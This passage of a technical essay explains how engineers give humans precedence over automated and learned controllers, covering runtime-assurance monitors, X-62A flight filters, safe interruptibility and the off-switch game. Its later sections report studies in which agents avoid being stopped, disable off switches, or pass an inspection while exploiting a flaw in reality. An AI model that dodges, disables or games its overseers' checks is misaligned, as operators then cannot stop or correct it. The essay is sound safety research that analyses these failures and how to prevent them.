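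h/p ≤ d ≤ a/(1 − p)

This range exists only if p is at least h/(h + a). In one example, h is 0.35 and a is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.636. In practice, attempts without an offer become worthwhile at about p = 0.68, and at p = 0.9 they are the best choice in 32 of 40 steps.

An engineer can use this to estimate how reliable an override must be before it is worth using, which a true-or-false property can't provide. In a lane-keeping example, switching control reduced the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with leaving the automation in charge, only slightly more than the 17.64% reduction from leaving the person in charge throughout. The example uses p = 0.6, while its costs give a threshold of 0.667, so the person never overrides the automation without an offer, and the whole improvement comes from agreed handovers.

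The published rule also has a mistake when p is below the threshold. With p = 0.4, d = 0.4 and the costs from the first example, it selects an agreed handover, which costs 0.55 to save 0.4. Doing nothing would cost less, but the proof doesn't include that comparison.

The model does not guarantee that human override takes precedence. If the probability p that an override attempt succeeds is below 1, the formula □(override → out = the person's command) is false. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three attempts at p = 0.6 leave a 6.4% chance that the automation is still in control. A takeover is certain only when the automation yields control, which defeats the purpose of an emergency stop.

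The probability p covers only whether an attempt to take over succeeds. The model assumes that the person knows all the costs, tries to take over exactly when it is worthwhile, and has the same goals as the automation. Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that p would have to come from observed interventions, and that other methods would be needed if the person and the automation had different goals.

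Some operator models let the automation affect the person in limited ways. Shaikh and Krishnan's driver gets tired when the cruise control slows the journey, and Bolton's operators react to what the interface shows. The engineer fixes these reactions in advance, and nothing else the automation does in these models changes what the person wants or knows. That is a reasonable simplification for a pump controller, but a learned agent might find actions that make people less likely to press stop.

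## What survives when the controller is a learned one?

A learned agent gets its behavior from training, not from rules that a programmer wrote, and it selects actions over time towards some objective. If an engineer replaced a car's route planner with such an agent, the proof that the stop-dominant latch obeys *stop* would not change, because the proof treats the start command as a free input. For the same reason, Alice's stop logic would still pass its seven checks if a neural network chose the acceleration.

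A precedence proof stays valid when developers retrain the neural network, and it avoids the need to verify the network directly, which is very hard. In aviation, developers have to show that software meets its requirements and does nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) points out that nobody can trace a network's source code back to requirements, because the behavior comes from training. Testing doesn't solve the problem either. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking et al., 2023) cites an estimate that it would take hundreds of billions of hours to show by testing that such a controller is safe.

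### Monitor, switch and fallback

Precedence ensures only that the machine obeys. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to safety, again without any proof about the network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, describes the design for drones and other aircraft. Its main parts are:

- An untrusted controller, which is normally in charge. It can be a neural network or any other software that nobody has verified to aviation standards.
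- A monitor, which checks the aircraft's state, the controller's commands or both.
- A switch, which passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.
- A verified fallback, such as a controller that levels the wings and climbs.

The guarantee covers only situations where the monitor can detect trouble and some fallback can deal with it. The designer has to work out which situations these are, and ASTM requires the designer to keep the aircraft within them. The designer must also account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

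Under the standard, a person can be either the untrusted controller or the fallback. In its example of ground collision avoidance, the pilot is untrusted, because a license doesn't rule out every way a pilot can fail. Using a person as the fallback is harder to justify, because a fallback must have its output ready when the monitor selects it, and drivers often need several seconds to take over.

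The standard has no separate place for a human override. The switch accepts its selection only from the monitor, so a stop button has to go through the monitor or act on the machine downstream of the switch. The monitor must also be able to return control to the untrusted controller after a recovery. If the stop button only selected the fallback, the monitor could return control to the neural network as soon as the aircraft was safe again. The override would not persist, so the designer still needs something like the stop latch.

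### When a stop command comes too late

A car traveling at v m/s toward a parked truck, with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s², needs v²/(2 × 5) meters to stop, which is 40 meters at 20 m/s. The recoverable states are those in which the truck is at least the car's stopping distance away. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but will crash whatever command it receives.

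The monitor can't wait until the truck is 40 meters away, because the switch needs time to act. Suppose this takes up to 0.5 seconds, and that the learned controller can accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s² in the meantime. In the worst case:

- Before the switch acts, the car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 meters and speeds up to 21 m/s.
- While braking, it travels 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 meters.

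The total is 54.35 meters. In general, with a delay τ, a greatest acceleration a and a braking deceleration b, the car needs:

vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

| Delay before the brakes act | Distance needed from 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 40.00 m |
| 0.1 s | 42.81 m |
| 0.5 s | 54.35 m |
| 1 s | 69.40 m |
| 2.72 s | 126.52 m |

The last row uses the average takeover time from the driving studies. A system that relies on the driver to brake would have to warn the driver more than twice as far from the truck as an automatic switch with a half-second delay would have to act.

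Suppose a person presses stop when the car is 50 meters from the truck, and the brakes come on half a second later. From then on, the stop command overrides everything the network sends. But in the worst case, the car is by then doing 21 m/s with 39.75 meters left, so it hits the truck at about 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) even though the override worked. If the car is already within 40 meters when the person presses stop, even an instant response would be too late to avoid a collision.

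The monitor prevents this by letting the network drive only while the truck is further away than the formula requires. Call this condition M. The engineer can combine it with the stop latch:

out = the network's command if M is true and L′ = 0, and full braking otherwise

This gives the person precedence and keeps the car safe. While M is true there is always room to brake, so pressing stop brings the car to a safe halt, provided that the controller reads the button whenever it checks M. Both proofs use only one fact about the network, its maximum acceleration, which depends on the engine and not on the training. The argument is weaker if the person takes the wheel instead of stopping the car, because they can then steer or accelerate out of the recoverable states, as the driver in the cruise-control study did.

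### NASA's proof with a black box

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, proves a general version of this argument. It uses Plaidypvs, a tool that adds continuous motion to PVS, the theorem prover that also checked the flight guidance modes. Plaidypvs can be used to reason about a system even if some of its components are undefined, so the untrusted controller can remain a black box.

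Let S mean that the system is safe at this moment, M that the monitor allows the untrusted controller to continue, and G that the state is recoverable. The monitor checks M at least once every τ seconds. The theorem is that S always holds if three conditions are met:

1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
2. If the untrusted controller runs from a safe state, with at most τ seconds between checks, S stays true. Whenever M is false, G is true.
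3. If the fallback starts from a state where G is true, S stays true however long it runs.

The proof proceeds one check at a time. If M is true at a check, the untrusted controller can continue, and the second condition keeps the system safe until the next check. If M is false at that next check, the state is still recoverable, so the fallback can take over, and the third condition keeps the system safe.

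The second condition depends on how often the monitor checks and on what the machine can do between checks. The third requires that the fallback work from *every* recoverable state. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 3 m/s², a monitor designed for 5 m/s² will intervene too late, and the theorem, though still true, will not apply to that car. In the worst case, a car that starts 54.35 meters from the truck would then hit it at about 13 m/s.

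One of the examples is a delivery drone that meets another aircraft head-on between tall buildings. The fallback moves the drone sideways with acceleration A until the two are a distance D apart, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. If each aircraft can fly at up to V, the gap closes at up to 2V, so the untrusted controller may fly only while the gap is greater than:

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 10 meters, V = 15 m/s, A = 5 m/s² and a check every half second, this distance is 10 + 30 × (0.5 + 2) = 85 meters. The proof places no limit on what the network does except its speed. In another example, an aircraft must stay within a circular airspace. It needs a warning zone around the edge at least as wide as the distance it can fly between two checks plus the diameter of its turn.

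A third example, in which one drone follows another, has a mistake in the published switching distance. Let d be the largest possible difference in speed. The published formula simplifies to the required spacing plus d²/(2A) − Aτ²/2, which implies that the drone needs *less* room if the monitor checks less often. With d = 10 m/s, A = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.5 seconds, the extra distance is about 9.4 meters. But the gap can shrink by 5 meters before the drone brakes and by another 10 while it brakes, so the drone needs 15 meters. The published formula may be a misprint of the one the computer checked, or the model may contain an assumption that the paper leaves out. Either way, an engineer who copied the published distance would build an unsafe monitor.

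### A badly trained network on the runway

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, tested runtime assurance on a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline of the runway or taxiway. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance from GPS, from edges and patterns in the camera image, and from inertial sensors. The system uses the monitor with the most confident estimate, then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the software for these choices, with a proof that the software meets them.

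The engineers deliberately trained the network badly. In one test, they trained it only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. In another, they trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both tests to keep the aircraft safe.

The order to slow down reduces needless stops on the runway. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts the distance to a quarter. The aircraft can therefore keep moving while the network's estimate improves or the monitors become more certain.

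The tests are good evidence that the design can contain a poor network. But Cofer questions whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network when the task is harder. They can on a runway, because the monitor only has to measure a distance and the fallback only has to stop the aircraft.

### A certification argument

A regulator has to accept the evidence for such a system before an aircraft can use it in service. Rowanhill and colleagues examined two sections of MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria, and identified two criteria that a complex neural controller could not easily meet by the usual methods. One requires developers to evaluate the software and eliminate hazardous events, and the other requires a plan for verifying all of the system's functions.

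Their solution uses a filter instead of a simple switch. If the network's command is unsafe, the filter replaces it with the closest safe one. The developers then have to verify the filter and a simpler set of properties of the network and the aircraft. Evidence for the filter includes:

- a reviewed model of how the aircraft moves, checked against more detailed simulations
- limits on wind and other disturbances
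- the known delays in the system
- a mathematical derivation of each safety constraint
- an analysis showing that the filter can satisfy all the constraints at once

The last item can be difficult. An aircraft that must stay inside a boundary and away from other traffic may reach a position where every turn that avoids the traffic crosses the boundary. The designer has to show that the filter acts early enough to prevent this.

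The argument fully meets the planning criterion but only partly meets the hazard criterion, because it covers only hazards that the filter's constraints exclude. A filter can prevent collisions even if the pilot cannot disconnect the network, so the pilot's ability to disconnect it needs a separate proof, such as one for □(disconnect → ¬ap) with the network in place of the autopilot.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

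The most demanding flights so far took place on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 the US Air Force uses for experiments. In 2023, learned agents flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots on board could independently disengage the agent but never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging about the agents, but it is not evidence that the switch works, because "if the pilot disengages the agent, the agent loses control" is vacuously true of any flight in which the pilot doesn't disengage it.

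The aircraft also has automatic "safety trips" that, according to the aviation news site The Air Current, monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that things still look bad for a moment after a trip, "but then they slowly get better". The trips date from the 1990s, and the Air Force left them unchanged when it installed the learned agents. This is probably the best practical evidence that old protections carry over to new controllers, although it comes from flight experience, not a formal proof.

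*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the hazards of a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly an X-62A or a Learjet in formation with another aircraft. A filter corrects the network's commands, safety trips can disconnect both the network and the filter, and the safety pilot can take control at any time. The trips confine the experiment to part of what the aircraft can do, which leaves the pilot room to recover. That room is like the extra distance the car needs when a slower fallback has to take over.

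Engineers have since flown a filter on the X-62A, with a human as the untrusted controller. In September 2024, a pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on acceleration, altitude and position in 14 tests. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how the filter mixed the pilot's command with that of a backup controller, which would make a level 180-degree turn:

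out = (1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup's command

Here λ = e^(−βh), where h is the smallest safety margin the filter predicts if the backup takes over now, and β sets how sharply the filter intervenes. λ is 1 when no margin is left, which gives the backup full control, and is close to but never exactly zero when the margin is large. The formula □(cmd → out = the pilot's command) is therefore false if read strictly, even when the pilot would not notice any difference.

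The filter kept the aircraft within its altitude limits, but the measured acceleration exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. In the model, acceleration never overshoots the commanded value, so limiting the command should have been enough, but the real aircraft did overshoot. The error was harmless with a limit of 4 g, but it shows why designers need a margin for inaccuracies in the model. The model also left out wind and treated the aircraft as a single point.

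A related filter has supervised a neural network trained by trial and error, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), the simulated X-62A starts off heading toward another aircraft, and the filter has to make it evade.

The Air Force has continued to fly learned agents. In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times. In *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, Ryan (2026) reports that a parallel program tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

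The Air Force and DARPA have also modified ordinary F-16s under a program called VENOM. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying one of them, with a pilot on board who can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The modification connects to the flight controls without changing the aircraft's core software. A proof that the switch gives the pilot precedence would have to include this connection in its model, because a proof about the original F-16 does not cover it.

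### Agents with no braking distance

The car's monitor needs only a few numbers, such as the distance to the truck and the greatest possible acceleration. The filter on the X-62A controlled just two quantities, roll rate and vertical acceleration, and could fall back on a level turn. An agent that works on computers may have no similarly small set of quantities to monitor or control, and no similar fallback.

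An agent with access to a company's email, servers and bank account might send a thousand emails or delete a database in half a second, and no equation of motion limits how much can change between two checks. Every program it can run is in effect another actuator. Stopping the agent is not always safe either. If someone halts it while it is moving customer records to a new system, half the records may end up in each system. A payment it has already sent may be impossible to recover.

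The monitor can also be hard to build. Measuring an aircraft's distance from a centerline is easy, but a monitor for an agent that writes software has to decide whether the software is harmful, which may be as hard as writing it. The agent must also be unable to interfere with the monitor, which requires an isolation proof like the one for seL4.

Engineers can sometimes build what is missing. For example, the bank could hold each payment for an hour, and the agent could work on a copy of the database until a separate program makes the changes permanent. The hour serves the same purpose as the braking distance, and the fallback is to cancel the payment or discard the copy. An engineer could prove the three conditions for payments and database changes, as long as the agent has no other way to make either.

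Doing the same for email is much harder, because nobody can make a recipient forget a message. The recipient might even be the operator with the stop button, and the theorem does not cover how a message from the agent affects the operator's decision to press it.

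## Why might a learned agent affect whether it is overridden?

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its customer by two routes. It earns a reward of 10 for completing a trip on the main road, but a person stops it on half of its trips there, for no good reason, and a stopped trip earns nothing. A detour earns 9, and nobody stops the robot on it. The main road earns ½ × 10 = 5 on average, so an agent that maximizes its expected reward takes the detour.

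After training, the robot would still obey any stop command but receives none, so □(stop → out = halt) is vacuously true on every trip. The proof is still sound because it treats *stop* as a free input, but the robot's choice of route now determines whether anyone presses the button.

A few stops are enough to cause this. If the person stops a share p of the trips on the main road, the detour is better when 10(1 − p) is less than 9, or when p is above 10%.

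The detour may be harmless or even desirable. If the person had been stopping the robot because the main road passes a school, they would probably prefer the detour too. But if the school is on the detour, where nobody is watching, the robot has learned to drive where it is most dangerous and least likely to be stopped. In both cases, the rewards are 10 and 9, and interventions fall from half of all trips to none, which a manager could easily mistake for better driving.

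*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, using mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. A robot on the detour can satisfy this definition, since it has not touched the mechanism. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead requires that agents "not try to prevent shutdown requests" in specified circumstances, which fits the case better. It is hard to test whether a trained robot is "trying" to do anything, so the formal accounts compare what an agent learns with and without overrides.

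### Learning as if nobody will press stop again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These interventions reduce the average reward for working outside to about 0.5. Because the learning algorithm treats the interventions as part of the task, the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in.

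Their definition of a safely interruptible agent uses three ingredients:

- I, a rule that determines when to interrupt the agent, for example when a signal arrives from a remote control.
- An interruption policy, which replaces the agent's own behavior during the interruption. It might be to stand still.
- θ, the probability that the interruption takes effect once the rule calls for it.

The agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule and any interruption policy, θ can rise to 1 over time while the agent's own learned behavior still approaches the best behavior for a world with no more interruptions. For example, the warehouse robot should halt when it rains and otherwise keep carrying boxes as if it would never rain again.

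While θ is below 1, the agent sometimes ignores a stop, so same-cycle precedence does not hold during training. Orseau and Armstrong allow this because a robot that people always stop at the same place can never learn what lies beyond it. They prove that the schedule θ = 1 − c/ln t is sufficient, where t is the step number and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent would ignore about 7% of stops at the millionth step and 5% at the billionth. A smaller c means fewer ignored stops but slower exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can grow faster. The ignored stops are a good reason to do a real machine's early training in simulation.

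### Two learning rules at a checkpoint

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for learning from rewards. Both keep a table of numbers Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry toward a target made up of the reward r and an estimate of what comes next. If s′ is the new state, and γ is a discount on later rewards, the targets are:

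- Q-learning: r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that actually came next

To compare them, split the main road into two steps. The robot enters the road for no reward and reaches a checkpoint, where it can drive on for 10 or halt for 0. On half of the trips, the person presses stop and the robot halts. With γ = 1 and little random exploration, the estimates settle at about these values:

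| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on at the checkpoint | 10 | 10 |
| Halt at the checkpoint | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the main road | 10 | 5 |
| Take the detour | 9 | 9 |
| Route chosen | Main road | Detour |
| Reward actually earned, on average | 5 | 9 |

Q-learning values the main road by the best action at the checkpoint, even though the person often prevents it. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually took there. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this difference is general. Q-learning is safely interruptible if the number of states is finite and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but standard Sarsa is not. A small change fixes this by calculating Sarsa's target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the person let the robot take that action. At the checkpoint, that policy would drive on, so entering the main road is worth 10 again.

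Q-learning's immunity depends on the training log recording the command that was executed, a detail an engineer could easily overlook. In the example, the log entry for a stopped trip reads "halt, reward 0", so the lost reward counts against halting. If the log instead recorded the command the agent sent before the arbiter replaced it, the entry would read "drive on, reward 0", the value of driving on would fall to 5, and Q-learning would take the detour too. An arbiter that replaces commands without informing the learning algorithm can therefore give the agent an incentive to avoid the arbiter.

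An agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it doesn't prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. The robot should not resist, but it should leave its work in a sensible state first. They think getting it to prepare this way may need a completely different solution.

An override can also cause problems after it ends. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone whose neural network remembers earlier observations. When a pilot or safety system takes over, the network's memory keeps updating from maneuvers it did not choose, and the drone is more likely to collide after the network regains control. In the best design, giving the network information about the interruption reduced these collisions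 by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse. The problem is degraded memory rather than avoidance of the override, but it shows that hiding every override from a learned controller can make it less safe.

### Behaving well only under inspection

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalized this work to any process that changes an agent's actions. The usual model of learning from rewards is a Markov decision process. It specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. They add one function:

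P(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π

For a stop button, P replaces the agent's action with "halt" whenever someone presses the button. Since P can depend on the whole policy π, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the agent and lets it act only if it passes the inspection. An agent can then avoid having its actions modified either by changing its situation, for example by taking a detour or disabling a switch, or by changing its policy so that it passes the inspection.

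Their main experiment lets an agent choose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit in both places. In simulation, the agent gets 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the corresponding rewards are 2 and 3. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, which reduces the agent's reward by 3. 10% of the time, the environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose, so that it explores both.

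The averages below follow from these rules. "Repaired Sarsa" is what Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa. The last row is an honest policy for comparison.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Repaired Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Standard Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
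| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

All 100 training runs produced these policies. Agents trained with Q-learning or repaired Sarsa ignore the supervisor, who catches them each time they enter reality. Standard Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not the one that affects the agent's present action, so the agent stays in the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and favor those that earn the most reward. They found a policy that behaves well in the test and exploits the flaw in reality.

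Langlois and Everitt describe the two lowest-scoring algorithms as arguably preferable because their misbehavior is obvious to the supervisor. A developer who compared only average rewards would choose the policy that cheats the inspection, because it scores higher than even the honest policy.

Langlois and Everitt also repeated an older experiment with an off switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a small grid in which an agent must cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the off switch. *Parenting* (2019) reports that an agent rewarded only for speed learned to press the button, while agents trained on a person's preferences never pressed it in 100 trials. For Langlois and Everitt's four algorithms, the result depended on whether the algorithm took modifications into account. Q-learning and repaired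 Sarsa left the off switch alone, while standard Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it.

The results were reversed in a second grid, where drinking a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later movements mostly random. Q-learning and repaired Sarsa drank it. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's changes to its actions also ignores changes caused by damage to itself, so a robot trained this way might drive through mud that clogs its steering. The designer can avoid this by recording the supervisor's changes as modified actions and treating the damage as part of the world.

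In these experiments, repaired Sarsa ignored the supervisor even though it learns about the policy it follows. This corrects the explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which attributes Q-learning's indifference to its being "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. An engineer therefore has to look at exactly what the algorithm optimizes. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that in such decision problems, an agent that ignores what it knows about the override generally does worse by its own measure. Ordinary efforts to improve performance will therefore tend to favor agents that take the override into account.

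### Following the arrows from decision to reward

Engineers can look for such an incentive before they train anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use diagrams in which an arrow leads from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. Let D be the agent's decision, X whether the person presses stop, and U the agent's reward. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control X if and only if it contains a path of arrows

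D → … → X → … → U

If no path leads from D to X, then no decision can change X. If no path leads from X to U, then changing X doesn't affect the reward. Conversely, whenever a path leads from D through X to U, some choice of numbers produces the incentive.

The delivery robot's route affects whether the person presses stop, and a stopped trip earns no reward, so both halves of the path are present. The formal definition compares the robot's reward with what it would be if X took the value that a different decision would have caused, with everything else unchanged. On the detour, the robot earns 9. If the person stopped it there as often as on the main road, it would earn 4.5, so part of the detour's value to the robot comes from its effect on the person.

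A precedence proof that treats *stop* as a free input assumes a diagram with no arrow from D to X. A real system may have many. The agent's speed affects how easily someone notices a problem, its status messages affect what the operator believes, and the number of false alarms it raises affects how quickly the operator reacts to the next one. An engineer who draws the diagram has to find these arrows, because the theorem can only use arrows that the diagram includes.

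Everitt and colleagues distinguish this incentive to influence X from an incentive to respond to X. Designers want a stop command to change what the agent does, but they don't want the agent to gain by changing whether the command comes.

A system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks may gain by changing a user's opinions, since those opinions affect what the user clicks. Rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences removes the causal link from changed opinions to reward. Some designs for stop buttons try to remove the corresponding link.

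The diagram shows whether an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. An agent that could gain 0.01 by discouraging the operator has the same diagram as one that could gain 4.5. The method also requires the designer to know what causes what, and it works poorly when relationships change over time, as an operator's trust in a machine usually does.

### When is it worth asking first?

The delivery robot gains nothing by accepting stops because they are random. A stop from someone who knows better could be useful to the agent. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study an agent whose aim is to benefit a person, but which is unsure what would benefit them. It has three options:

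- Act at once, bypassing the off switch.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the agent off.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent waits and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent therefore does better by leaving the switch working.

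Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the person errs half the time, waiting is worth 1, and the agent does better by bypassing the switch.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. More generally, if the action is good with probability q, and q is at least one half, acting is worth 10(2q − 1) and waiting is worth 10(q − e). Waiting is better exactly when e is less than 1 − q, meaning that the person is wrong less often than the agent would be if it acted without waiting.

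| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never better |

This is worrying for capable agents, because a more confident agent will wait only for a more reliable person. In the last row, the agent is certain, so it is indifferent about waiting for a perfect person and prefers to bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake. An agent that is 99% sure without justification makes the same calculation as one whose confidence is justified.

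A fixed error rate may be too pessimistic, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore let the person allow an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person is wrong about 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but 45% of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. If the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better of its other two options is:

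σ² × s − |μ| × c

s is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains from the person's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the person's choices were random. The delivery robot gains nothing from the person's knowledge, so only the second term applies to it.

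The agent's preference for bypassing the switch isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where giving the passenger an off switch would be irresponsible. In their calculations, the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making agents as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the agent more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

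Later work has changed the assumptions, but the basic tradeoff remains. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) argues that the original results for imperfect people relied on unrealistic assumptions about the agent's beliefs and the person's errors, and analyzes the game without them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is imperfectly rational, the agent will disable the switch unless it is uncertain. But uncertainty does not guarantee that the agent will defer.

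The game also assumes that the person is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources may do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, an agent that treats its goal as settled and expects to learn or gain nothing from human intervention, so that an override can only hinder it, whatever its goal is.

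*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that caring about the long run makes an agent more useful but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. Suppose the delivery robot has no detour and could disable its stop button by giving up 20 units of reward once, which would raise its average reward on the main road from 5 to 10 a day. If each day's reward counts half as much as the previous day's, the extra reward is worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10, so the robot leaves the button alone. If each day's reward counts 90% as much as the previous day's, the extra reward is worth 50, so the robot gains more by disabling the button than it gives up.

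### A helpful agent that doesn't ask

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an agent that has the right goal and a fully rational overseer may sometimes act without waiting for permission if each of them knows something the other doesn't.

In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

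| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing from being asked. On version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1.

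They can do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. The person can then infer from the question that the code is for version 2.0, and refuses if they have version 1.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best they can achieve. This plan bypasses the person half the time, even though the assistant has no bad motive and the person makes no mistakes.

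Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant's best plan is to run one kind of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person decides less often. Letting the assistant send messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which adding one possible message changes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

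If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, there is again a best plan in which it always asks. Telling the person everything would be easy with two kinds of code, but much harder for an agent that has read ten thousand documents before proposing an action. In the model, asking also has no drawbacks, and there is only one decision. A real operator's time is limited, which gives the agent another reason not to ask.

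A designer could reasonably accept a lower average in exchange for always being asked. In the first example, the average would be 0.75 lower. This tradeoff might be worthwhile because the higher average depends on the assistant having exactly the right goal, and the off switch is there in case it doesn't.

### Controllers that never plan around the button

Many engineers would reply that all this has little to do with their machines. The network that steered an aircraft along a runway for Collins Aerospace estimated its distance from the centerline. It did not choose between routes, predict what the safety pilot would do or earn a reward for finishing the trip. For a controller like this, the reply seems right. Training favors avoiding an override only if all of these are true:

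- Overrides, or something with similar effects, occur during training.
- They lower the score that training optimizes.
- The controller's actions can change how often they occur.
- The learning algorithm takes the lower score into account, as standard Sarsa does and Q-learning, with the right training log, does not.

An engineer can often rule out at least one of these conditions. For example, a network trained in a simulator without a stop button, and never updated afterwards, does not meet the first condition. It might still avoid the button by accident, but training never rewarded it for doing so.

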